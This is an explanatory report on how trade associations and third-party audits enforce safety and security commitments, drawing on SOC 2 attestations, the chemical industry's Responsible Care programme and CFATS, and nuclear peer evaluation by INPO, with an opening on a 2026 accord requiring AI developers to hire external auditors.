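# Trade associations and third-party audits as ways to enforce security and AI safety commitments

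## What trade associations can enforce and what audit firms can check

Companies that promise to protect data, run plants safely or restrain a dangerous technology often rely on private bodies to check that they keep the promise. A trade association is a body that companies in one industry join and fund, and it may set conditions of membership. In a third-party audit, an outside firm checks a company's claims or practices against stated criteria and writes a conclusion. Industries use the two together or separately. An association can write a code and require each member to hire an auditor, or a large customer can demand an audit where no association exists.

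On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would each hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models (CNA, 2026). The commitment comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document from September 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord doesn't set auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods or penalties, and doesn't require the results to be published. It also isn't backed by any law that specifies what the auditors must do or what happens if they report problems. The value of the arrangement therefore depends on what an outside auditor can detect and who can penalize a company for what the auditor finds.

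### Why rivals police one another

Competitors have little obvious reason to fund a body that might punish them, and most do not. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* counts only about seven national trade associations in the United States, out of thousands, that had written codes of environmental practice for their members by the early 2000s. In the industries that had codes, companies shared a bad public reputation. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in March 1989, public opinion of the whole oil industry fell, not only of Exxon, and the American Petroleum Institute launched an environmental code the following year. Forestry companies commissioned opinion research at about the same time and learned that about 55% of respondents did not believe the industry practised sustainable forestry.

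Nash's comparison with drug makers helps explain the pattern. A 1998 study attributed more than 100,000 American deaths a year to the side effects of medicines, yet the pharmaceutical industry kept a fairly good reputation and had no plans for a code. Patients experience the benefit of a medicine directly. Oil, chemical and pulp producers sell mostly to other manufacturers, so the public sees their accidents but rarely their products, and tends not to tell one firm from another. A code is also more likely where a few very large firms dominate, because they bear most of the damage to the industry's name and can afford the fixed cost of drafting one.

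The working paper *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) treats this shared reputation as a commons, like a fishery. Outsiders know little about how any one firm behaves, so a careful firm has trouble proving that it is careful and suffers when a careless rival has an accident. The threat of regulation works in much the same way, since a new statute would bind careful and careless firms alike. If the industry can persuade legislators that it polices itself, every firm avoids the statute. Leaders from the AI developers Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report relayed in September by Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had prompted the talks with a July essay proposing a body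 similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers.

Because an industry's reputation is a commons, some firms will free ride by staying outside the association and benefiting from the better reputation its members build. The programme can still survive, since Lenox cites work by Segerson and Dawson showing that some firms will keep it going as long as membership costs them less than the regulation that would follow its collapse. Firms that do join pose a more serious problem.

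Poor performers have the most to gain from a membership badge, which suggests quality to customers and is evidence in a lawsuit that the company followed accepted practice. If the association admits any applicant that pays its dues, a company with a bad record can get these benefits cheaply. Economists call this adverse selection: the programme attracts the members the association least wants. Shirking, or moral hazard, can affect even firms that joined in good faith. A member keeps all the money it saves by cutting safety spending, but shares the reputation that the spending would improve with every other member, so without inspection it has a reason to spend less. Lenox and his co-author Andrew King found signs of both problems in the American chemical industry's programme during years when members monitored themselves.

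Screening applicants deals with adverse selection, but it does nothing about members that let their standards slip later. Preventing shirking requires repeated checks and a credible penalty. Older commercial communities had such penalties. Some New England lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of neighbours who overfished, and the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean ostracised merchants who broke their code. Modern associations have far fewer options. Property law rules out the lobstermen's method, antitrust law forbids competitors to organise a boycott, and Lenox expects even fines to attract the suspicion of antitrust authorities. Members must accept any remaining penalty voluntarily, because they can always resign. Associations also depend on members' dues, so their staff are reluctant to expel anyone.

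Some sociologists reply that shame, peer pressure and gradually changing professional norms can hold members to a code without formal penalties. Lenox doubts this based on evidence from the chemical industry, at least for the early 1990s. That evidence covers only one industry in one period, so informal pressure might still work in industries whose members know each other better or fear each other's accidents more.

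### Who can impose a penalty, and on whom

Penalties for breaking a safety or security promise come from three places, and much confusion about self-regulation comes from treating them as one.

Membership-based enforcement depends on a company belonging to a private body, which can censure the company, fine it under the body's own rules, or expel it. Contract-based enforcement comes from a business partner that the company needs, such as a card network or a browser maker, which can charge the company under their contract or stop dealing with it. State-backed enforcement relies on law and includes fines, the loss of a licence, and the power to demand documents or entry. It is still state-backed when a private body applies it with legal authority, as FINRA does. A company can leave an association by sending a letter, but it must give up the trade that depends on a needed partner to escape that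 partner, and it must usually give up the business or leave the country to escape the law.

A single rule can fall into more than one category. Nash describes the code of the American chemical distributors' association, which obliges members to stop doing business with customers whose practices conflict with it. This rule is a condition of membership for the distributor and a contract penalty for the customer, which is not a member. Nash saw a general trend of associations imposing codes on suppliers and distributors as a condition of trade.

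A voluntary promise can also acquire some legal force. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, could act against AI companies that publicly make the accord's commitments and then break them. Enforcement would depend on the FTC learning of the breach and choosing to bring a case.

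Auditors are themselves subject to a mixture of these powers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, posted a notice in AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* about anonymous allegations against a vendor of compliance services. It said it would take action with respect to its members if auditors involved had fallen short of professional standards, and would refer unlicensed firms to the state boards of accountancy. The institute can penalize only its members, while the boards' powers come from statute.

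Any scheme needs someone to set the standard, someone to check compliance, and someone to punish breaches. A trade association may do all three, or the jobs may be split among different bodies. A scheme can do one job well and leave another undone. An audit checks compliance, but it doesn't mean that anyone will act on the result, as people may assume when they hear that a company "has had an audit".

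When a standard is weak, the other two jobs can accomplish little. In Nash's account, the textile industry's environmental code required members only to describe how they had worked with suppliers and customers on environmental concerns. A code of the American Chemistry Council required companies shipping chemicals to take measures "appropriate to the risk level", but let each company decide what those were. An auditor could confirm full compliance with either code and learn little about safety. Nash ranks codes by how reliably they produce the conduct they describe. The lowest rank involves declaring a commitment, followed by setting a policy, then setting targets, and finally auditing performance and publishing the results.

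### How a SOC 2 examination works

The SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report is the most familiar security audit in the technology industry. It is an attestation, an audit firm's formal opinion on whether a company's statement about its controls for security and related matters is fairly made. A control is a procedure or technical measure meant to prevent or detect a failure, such as requiring a manager's approval before an employee gains access to a database. Companies that store data or run software for others commission these reports because their customers cannot each send inspectors.

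ANS's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) is a typical example. ANS is a hosting and cloud company in Manchester, and the report covers one of its services from August 2024 to July 2025.

The company first writes a description of the system under examination, identifies the risks to it and lists the controls that address them. It also selects the criteria, which the AICPA publishes under five headings: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. ANS chose only security. Management then signs a statement, called the assertion, that the description is accurate and that the controls were suitably designed and operated effectively.

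In an assertion-based engagement, the auditor gives an opinion on something the company has already measured. MNCPA, the Minnesota society of accountants, contrasts this with another type of engagement under the same standards, in which the accountant does the measuring. The ANS auditor worked under the assertion-based standard. It had to understand the system, assess where the description or the controls might be wrong, and gather evidence.

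The evidence an auditor needs depends on the type of report. For a Type 1 report, the auditor considers whether the controls, as designed on a single date, would meet the criteria if people followed them. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests how the controls operated over a period, often a year. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists these tests and their results among a Type 2 report's components. A company that adopted an approval rule on Monday could obtain a favourable Type 1 report dated Tuesday, but to obtain a favourable Type 2 report it must show that managers gave the approvals throughout the period.

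For the Type 2 tests, the auditor interviews staff, inspects records and settings, watches some procedures and repeats others. If a control operates hundreds or thousands of times a year, the auditor tests a sample. The criteria, controls and tests fill more than 100 pages of the ANS report. If a control did not work as described for any item tested, the auditor records an exception beside the test. An exception does not automatically change the auditor's overall opinion. The auditor judges whether it is isolated, whether another control made up for it, and whether it is serious enough to matter to a reader. Management may add a response, but in ANS's case the auditor did not examine it.

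The examination ends with the auditor's opinion. An unqualified opinion means that the auditor found the assertion sound "in all material respects". The auditor may instead qualify the opinion by naming a criterion that the company failed to meet, give an adverse opinion, or decline to give any opinion for lack of evidence. A favourable opinion gives "reasonable assurance", which is high but short of certainty. Accountants also sell reviews, which give only "limited assurance". A review requires significantly less work on the reliability of the evidence, according to a Journal of Accountancy article on proposed revisions to these standards. A company that uses the word "audit" in a press release could mean an examination, a review or something else.

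The ANS auditor restricts the report to the company, its current and prospective customers and business partners, practitioners who serve them, and regulators, all with enough knowledge to understand it. The AICPA's framework also includes a report for general readers, which comes from the SOC for Cybersecurity examination. That examination normally covers an organisation's whole cybersecurity programme, while SOC 2 covers one or more systems.

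Outsiders can easily miss that difference in scope. ANS runs part of its service on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but its auditor examined neither Microsoft's controls nor the measures that ANS assumes its customers take. The auditor's opinion holds only if both worked. A different method includes the supplier's controls in the examination, but the company's management decides whether to use it. The opinion also covers only a past period. The auditor warns that staff may make mistakes or circumvent controls, and that controls that worked during that period may later stop working.

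The SOC 2 auditor assesses whether controls give reasonable assurance that the company met its own service commitments, judged by the criteria, but not whether the company promised enough. ANS's commitments include encrypting customer data and restricting each user to the information their role requires, which are sensible promises to a hosting customer. An AI developer, however, could obtain a clean report on the system that serves its customers while the system description leaves out the research cluster that holds its newest model. Even a report that covered the cluster would address who can access the model, and would not establish whether the model can help someone build a weapon.

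The profession is trying to close some of this gap. The accounting firm KPMG expects forthcoming changes to the SOC 2 criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the AICPA and the company AIUC have begun to offer SOC 2 examinations together with a certification of AI agents that includes quarterly technical testing. Desai runs an audit firm that sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in demand for it. But she also warns that an evaluator can accept a narrow assignment, report favourably, and leave customers with the impression that the whole system passed, and this warning could hurt her own trade as much as help it. The company that defines the assignment usually also chooses and pays the auditor.

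### What a sample can find

Suppose a company grants employees access to a sensitive system 10,000 times in a year, and its rule requires a manager's approval each time. The auditor picks 25 grants at random and checks each one for the approval.

If 5% of the grants are faulty, the chance that all 25 picks are sound is 0.95^25, or about 0.28, so the auditor has about a 72% chance of finding at least one fault. If 1% are faulty, that chance falls to 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%. At the 1% rate, 100 people obtained access without approval during the year, and the auditor will probably find none of these cases.

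By the same arithmetic, a clean sample of 25 is weak evidence that faults are rare. If 11% of items were faulty, a sample that size would still contain no faults about one time in twenty. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one fault, the auditor needs 59 items when the true rate is 5%, and about 300 when it is 1%. Larger samples cost more, and an auditor may reasonably stop at 25 if other controls back up this one.

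Sampling works fairly well for detecting habits. If managers routinely approve requests without proper review, a sample of 25 will usually reveal it. But any particular grant among the 10,000 has only a 1 in 400 chance of being sampled, and some promises are meant to prevent harm that a single event can cause in full, such as a thief copying a model's parameters.

Sampling fails when someone conceals an event, because the auditor draws the sample from a list, in this case of access requests. If an administrator gives a friend access without filing a request, the auditor could test all 10,000 entries and not find it. Careful auditors try to confirm that the list is complete, for instance by comparing it with the system's own log of who holds access. This helps catch careless omissions, but not those of someone who can also edit the log. A whistleblower, or an investigator who can demand records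 the company did not offer, then has a better chance of uncovering what happened.

### When a breach does not pay

Finding a breach changes conduct only if something follows from it. A simple condition from the economics of deterrence shows how much has to follow. Let p be the chance that someone detects the breach and punishes it, S the size of the penalty, and g what the company gains by the breach. For a company that weighs only expected money, the breach does not pay when

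p × S > g.

Suppose a company would gain $50 million by skipping a safety test and releasing a product early. The chance of detection is 0.3, and the worst penalty is expulsion from an association whose membership is worth $20 million to the company. The expected loss is 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million, which leaves an expected net gain of $44 million. At that chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed about $167 million to make the breach unprofitable.

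Better auditing cannot solve the problem in this case. Even if the association caught every breach (p = 1), the company would lose $20 million and keep a gain of $50 million. Writing a fine of $167 million into the association's rules would not work either, because a member facing such a fine would resign. Since members can leave, no penalty that rests on membership alone can exceed what the membership is worth to them.

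The maximum penalty rises when people outside the association care about membership. If a major customer buys only from members, and its contract is worth $300 million, expulsion costs the company $320 million. The expected loss is then $96 million, so the breach is no longer profitable, even though the association's own powers have not changed.

The value of p is also doubtful, because it covers every step from the event to the punishment, and each step can fail. If an auditor's sample has a 22% chance of exposing the breach, and the association acts on half of the bad reports, p is 0.11 and the necessary penalty rises to about $455 million. If a breach is outside the audit's scope or never enters the records, p is near zero when detection depends on the auditor, and no realistic penalty makes up for that.

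The condition leaves out other reasons why companies keep or break commitments. Managers may care about safety for its own sake, or fear an accident more than a fine. Many breaches are mistakes that nobody weighed in advance, and an auditor who points them out may do more good than any penalty. When a company does weigh the gain against the penalty, the condition applies to government penalties too. A statute with a maximum fine of $10 million would leave the company in the example $40 million ahead even if the agency caught it every time.

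## Chemical plants: an industry code before and after outside audits

For about fifteen years, the American chemical industry's trade association relied on members' own reports of their progress under its safety and environmental code. It then required them to hire outside auditors. Federal law requires chemical plants to report toxic releases and serious accidents whether or not their owners belong to the association, so economists have been able to compare members with non-members in both periods. Such a comparison is possible in few other industries.

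### A code without an inspector

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the company later had a leak at its plant in Institute, West Virginia. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polling in which the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded by adopting a programme called Responsible Care in 1988. Its members ratified the programme in October 1989, and from then on every member had to accept it. The association had about 180 members in the late 1990s, and they made most of the industry's output by volume.

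Responsible Care consisted of ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes dealt with pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, customers' handling of products, and emergency planning with the surrounding community. They specified what a company should do without setting the results it should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning a production process or using less paper in its offices.

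Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association's stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had expelled none by the time King and Lenox wrote. It relied instead on embarrassment and advice, an approach one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Executives of leading companies regularly met those of lagging companies and could press them to catch up.

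In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy organisation, tested the members' openness by telephoning 192 of their facilities with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), 58% responded and only 17% of those, about 19 facilities, answered all nine questions. In 1996 the association introduced a voluntary review by industry peers, who looked at companies' management processes but did not check emissions or compliance with the law. When the advocacy group repeated its calls in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

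### Pollution under self-assessment

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took emissions data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which manufacturers report each year. Because a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, they gave more weight to chemicals for which a smaller spill triggers an emergency response. The trigger is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

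Large plants normally emit more than small ones, and makers of artificial fibres emit more than makers of industrial gases. For each year and each branch of the industry, King and Lenox therefore estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would be expected to emit. They scored each plant by the difference:

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from size and branch.

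A plant with a positive score was dirtier than its peers. Companies whose plants had high scores were more likely to belong to the association, as were large companies and those with well-known names. Adverse selection would produce this pattern. King and Lenox also suggest that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The researchers found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join after 1990 or that clean ones were leaving.

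Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This difference was statistically significant in the main analysis, meaning that chance was an unlikely explanation, but it did not hold in a stricter test that compared each plant or firm only with itself over time. That comparison removes any permanent difference between members and non-members, but it can measure the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the study, and there were few of them. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement. They were more confident that it had not made members improve faster than other firms.

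The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped mainly by directing outside attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss much of its benefit to the public.

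Any such comparison must account for the fact that companies choose whether to join. A company whose plants are hard to clean up might join to get advice, and its slow progress would then reflect its plants rather than the programme. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that join and those that don't. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a company joins but do not directly affect pollution at the plant in question.

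*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's work, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Membership then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, so it is more likely to join. Its Louisiana plant would then become a member plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The method assumes that the work in New Jersey does not also make it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested that assumption statistically, but it is a demanding one for a company that can reuse its engineering at other plants.

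The published study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution intensity, which adjusts for how much a plant produces, rose by 15.1%. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the effect of membership offset more than three years of normal progress. The draft, which covered fewer plants, reported an increase of only 7–9% in the intensity of air pollution, and only in some versions of the analysis. The size of the harm evidently depends a good deal on the sample and the method. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average, and that finding is more reliable than any particular percentage.

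### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution did not

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They examined 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or hospitalised at least three. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%.

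In the raw figures, member plants had more accidents than non-member plants, at 1.59 versus 1.12 per 100 plants a year. The reduction appears only after adjusting for the kind of company that joined. For this adjustment, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used an instrument, the share of a firm's toxic emissions that federal air rules already required it to control. A firm with a high share gave up little by pledging to cut pollution, so it was more likely to join. The share was unlikely to affect accidents directly, because a filter on a chimney does little to prevent an explosion.

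After this adjustment, the model implies that member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year if their owners had stayed out, almost four times the rate at non-member plants. Member plants may well have been more dangerous to begin with, but the adjustment is large and the data contained only 304 accidents. The main estimate is significant at the 10% level, looser than the customary 5%, and the estimated effect on fatal accidents was not significant even at that level. When the two economists instead matched member plants with similar non-member plants, the reduction shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The code probably prevented some accidents in these years, though perhaps far fewer than the 69% figure suggests.

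Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast with pollution to what each kind of improvement costs a company. Managers can prevent many accidents by paying attention to safety, and workers have good reason to cooperate. Fewer accidents also mean lower insurance and liability costs. Cutting toxic releases usually requires investment in new equipment, and because the law did not restrict several of the chemicals, a company might get no return on it. In terms of the deterrence condition set out earlier, the gain from breaking the promise is small for safety but can be large for pollution. A code with no real penalty is more likely to work where keeping the promise already saves money, and an annual report that the chief executive must sign may be enough of a reminder.

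Even this benefit may not have lasted. Li and her co-authors ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme worked mainly in its early years, or that other companies had caught up.

### What changed when the auditors came

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules covered 75% of the activities in the original code by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Membership therefore meant less, and some companies had begun to distance themselves from the programme. In June 2002 the association approved a requirement that every member be certified by an independent, accredited audit firm. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. They must renew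 the certificate every three years.

The auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants. They check whether it has a working system for setting goals, acting on them, measuring progress and correcting mistakes. They don't certify that emissions are below any particular level. After the reform, members could no longer grade themselves, but the standard still did not require a particular result, so a company with modest goals could pass if it had a well-run system for meeting them.

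Economists measured the effect of the audits using difference-in-differences, which compares the change among members after 2005 with the change among non-members over the same years. This method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the audits.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants over the period from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible average effect of certification on emissions. The result held under several sets of assumptions.

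Their 2013 draft, which used a somewhat larger sample of 935 plants, shows that emissions fell by about the same percentage at member and non-member plants. A simpler analysis in pounds could have suggested that certification worked. Before certification, the average member plant released about 96,000 pounds more toxic material into the air each year than the average non-member plant. Afterwards the gap was about 38,000 pounds. But member plants were dirtier at the start, and an equal percentage cut removes more pounds from a dirtier plant.

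Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period. They too found no statistically significant effect, whether or not they accounted for the kind of company that chooses to join.

### How much a null result rules out

A finding of "no discernible effect" doesn't rule out an effect, and the size of the effect that remains plausible depends on the precision of the estimate. In the main percentage-based model of the 2013 emissions draft, the best estimate is that certification raised emissions by about 5%, with a margin of error running from a cut of about 12% to a rise of about 26%. This makes it unlikely that audits cut members' emissions by a quarter, but a worthwhile cut of 10% is still possible.

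The draft also contains some signs of a delayed benefit. Members' emissions fell relative to those of other plants in 2009 and 2010, which may be because audits take several years to change how a plant operates. But plants also changed their output after the financial crisis for reasons unrelated to auditing, and the published study still found no effect on average.

Accidents are too rare to support a firm conclusion in either direction. The 2014 draft of the accident study recorded 150 accidents in 21,741 plant-years (one plant-year is one plant observed for one year). At their average rate in that sample, member plants would have had about 20 accidents in the six years after certification began. If audits had prevented a quarter of them, the total would have dropped to about 15, which could easily happen by chance alone.

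Both drafts also leave out plants that moved between the member and non-member groups. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it excludes one way an audit requirement could work. If the prospect of an audit persuaded careless companies to resign, that would reduce the association's adverse selection problem. A study restricted to companies that stayed could not detect this effect.

The association's membership records could have helped to settle this question. Li and her co-authors asked for them repeatedly, by telephone and email, but the association refused, even though it advertises outside verification as a reason to trust its members. The researchers therefore had to assume that any firm listed as a member in both 2001 and 2005 had belonged throughout the years between.

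### The case that the reforms helped

Andrew King, whose early study did much to damage the programme's reputation, later judged it more favourably. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that the industry, after some initial resistance, responded constructively by changing the programme's leadership, bringing in outside verification and designing a system to discipline and help companies that fell short. His more recent research, he writes, "seems to suggest" that these steps had a positive effect. It found that members had become more likely to operate management systems that reduced the generation of toxic chemicals, and that the programme had raised the share prices of chemical firms.

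The evidence he gives for this is thin. The article he cites on management systems appeared in 2005, the year certification became mandatory, so it cannot have measured the effects of mandatory audits. Vidovic and her co-authors read the same article as showing that certification told outsiders about a company's efforts but was not associated with lower emissions. A higher share price shows that investors were less worried, which helps the industry's reputation but doesn't establish that plants became cleaner.

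Better support comes from ISO 14001, the international environmental management standard on which the association modelled its certification. Two of the more careful studies, Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006), found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. However, most of the certified plants had sought certification voluntarily, and a company that volunteers for an audit may be more willing to act on it than one whose trade association requires it.

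The American Chemistry Council reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that since 2017 its members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6%, greenhouse gas intensity by 14% and sulphur oxide intensity by 39%. It also says that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits. These figures are self-reported and have no comparison group, so non-members may have improved by as much, as they did in the 1990s. The intensity figures measure emissions relative to output, so total emissions can rise while intensity falls.

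### Security: a private code and a lapsed federal programme

After the attacks of September 2001, the industry had to consider people who might steal its chemicals or release them on purpose. The association adopted a Responsible Care Security Code in 2002. Members sorted their sites into tiers by risk and assessed each site's weaknesses. The certification that began in 2005 covered security, so the same accredited firms that examined how a company handled pollution and worker safety also examined how it handled security. As elsewhere in the programme, they certified a management system. Certification shows customers that the company has a procedure for finding weaknesses, but an intruder might still be able to get into one of its sites.

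The code applied only to the association's members. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that little was known about security at other plants. The association could not find out, because it has no right to enter non-members' plants.

Congress created the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007 for plants inside and outside the association. According to Security Magazine's *US Senate passes bill to extend CFATS* (2020), the programme covered high-risk facilities that held more than a threshold amount of certain hazardous chemicals. The list included more than 300 chemicals. Covered facilities had to assess their vulnerabilities, put security measures in place and admit federal inspectors. The federal rules adopted the idea of risk tiers and site assessments from the industry's own code. The association supported the programme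 and applauded the Senate's passage of a three-year extension in 2020.

The legal authority for CFATS expired at the end of July 2023. The House had voted 409–1 to renew it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage before the Senate's summer break, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, could no longer enforce the rules at about 3,300 high-risk facilities, but it encouraged them to keep their security measures. CISA's roughly 100 inspectors turned to a separate voluntary programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. Kelly Murray, who led the agency's chemical security work, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the country was without a regulatory programme of this kind for the first time in 15 years.

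The lapse continued well past the summer break. In February 2024 the law firm Williams Mullen advised clients in *EPA Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Lapse* that the agency could not require compliance until Congress acted. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee would have set aside $70 million to administer the programme until September 2026, but inspectors also need legal authority. It is unconfirmed whether Congress has restored that authority since 2024.

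The private code continued through the lapse because it depends on membership, not a statute. It is broader than CFATS in some respects. It belongs to a programme that also covers pollution, worker safety and distribution, and it can apply to a member's site that holds too little of a listed chemical to count as high-risk under the federal rules.

The association's programme covers far fewer dangerous sites than CFATS did. The association counts nearly 1,200 audited facilities, while CFATS regulated about 3,300. Even if every audited facility were on the federal list, about 2,100 high-risk sites, or nearly two-thirds, would be outside the programme. Some of their owners may belong to other associations with their own codes, such as the chemical distributors. The rest have had no outside body to make them maintain their security while the federal authority was lapsed. A member that finds the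 association's security code too expensive can also avoid it by resigning.

In a sponsored article, *Congress must act on chemical security before terrorists do* (2023), the American Chemistry Council urged Congress to restore the federal programme and did not present its own code as a replacement. The industry had built the code partly to head off regulation, but asking for regulation makes sense once members are already paying for security, because a statute puts the same cost on competitors that never joined. The association also said that CFATS was the only programme through which companies could check their staff against the FBI's terrorist screening database. An audit firm can confirm that a company carries out background checks, but neither the firm nor the association can give the company access to that database.

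## Nuclear operators: peer inspection with a regulator behind it

Two organizations inspect American nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses each plant, inspects it, and can fine its owner or order it to shut down. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that the utilities fund and govern, sends people with nuclear experience to judge how well the plant performs. Unlike the chemical industry's auditors, INPO examines equipment and how staff do their jobs as well as management systems, so its history is a better test of what an industry body can achieve when its inspectors know the work.

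### Why the utilities founded INPO

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission concluded that meeting federal requirements was not enough, and that the industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence". The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year.

Nuclear operators had strong reasons to care about each other's plants. Like chemical companies, they shared a reputation, and a regulator that finds a fault at one reactor may require changes at all similar ones. Federal law also requires the owners of large reactors to help pay compensation after a major accident at any of them. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, makes the same point to companies now entering the industry. He said in an interview that a significant event at any plant "creates challenges for the entire industry"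 (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

INPO has no legal authority over its members. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that INPO relied on peer pressure and shared experience. It set objectives above the NRC's minimum requirements and let each utility decide how to meet them. The members also control INPO, whose board in 2007 consisted of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents of member utilities, according to INPO's own account in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

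### What happens in an evaluation

INPO's evaluators are nuclear specialists. Place held leadership jobs at four nuclear stations before he joined as a senior evaluator. The institute has about 300 staff and borrows about 60 more from the industry, which means many of the people judging a plant have worked at one like it.

The evaluators compare the plant with INPO's performance objectives and write up each serious gap, with its causes, as an "area for improvement". Under the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO, the utility must answer each of these in writing, and evaluators follow up on the answers at the next evaluation. INPO also reviews how a utility's headquarters supports its plants, which the NRC does not usually examine. GAO reported in 1991 that evaluations were about 17 months apart. INPO now also collects performance data from every station and sorts the stations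 into four categories by how much attention they need. Almost 70% are in the category that needs the least.

Each site receives a numerical rating, with 1 the best. INPO does not publish the ratings, but accounts of the system describe its president showing them privately to the industry's chief executives. A chief executive with a badly rated plant then has to face the people who would share the consequences of an accident there. An anonymous contributor to a 2012 thread on the NukeWorker forum wrote that a good rating also keeps a plant's insurance rate lower. This is weak evidence, but if it's right, insurers, which the utility needs, charge more when a plant is poorly rated.

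INPO accredits the training programmes that the NRC requires plants to have, and the NRC reviews the accreditation process every year. A five-person panel decides whether to renew each accreditation. Three of its members must come from outside the nuclear utilities, whereas INPO's own board is made up of utility executives.

### Peach Bottom: warnings the company could ignore

The *Peach Bottom chronology* by TMIA, a local watchdog group, quotes some of INPO's private warnings to the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. It reports that a December 1984 evaluation found "clear evidence of declining performance" and described the problems as longstanding. A later evaluation, apparently from 1985 or early 1986, listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how staff did their jobs. Several operators had been reading unauthorised material. INPO's president,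 Zack Pate, warned that poor radiation controls could spread contamination beyond the site. He told the head of the company that nothing would improve "until you personally acknowledge the need" for change.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Control room operators had repeatedly slept on duty, and staff had played video games and fought with rubber bands and paper balls. In September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, blamed sloppy management and told the company's executives that the plant would not restart soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO visited again in October and found that the company had taken "little clearly demonstrable action" to make corporate managers accountable. Pate called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", as TMIA's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* recounts.

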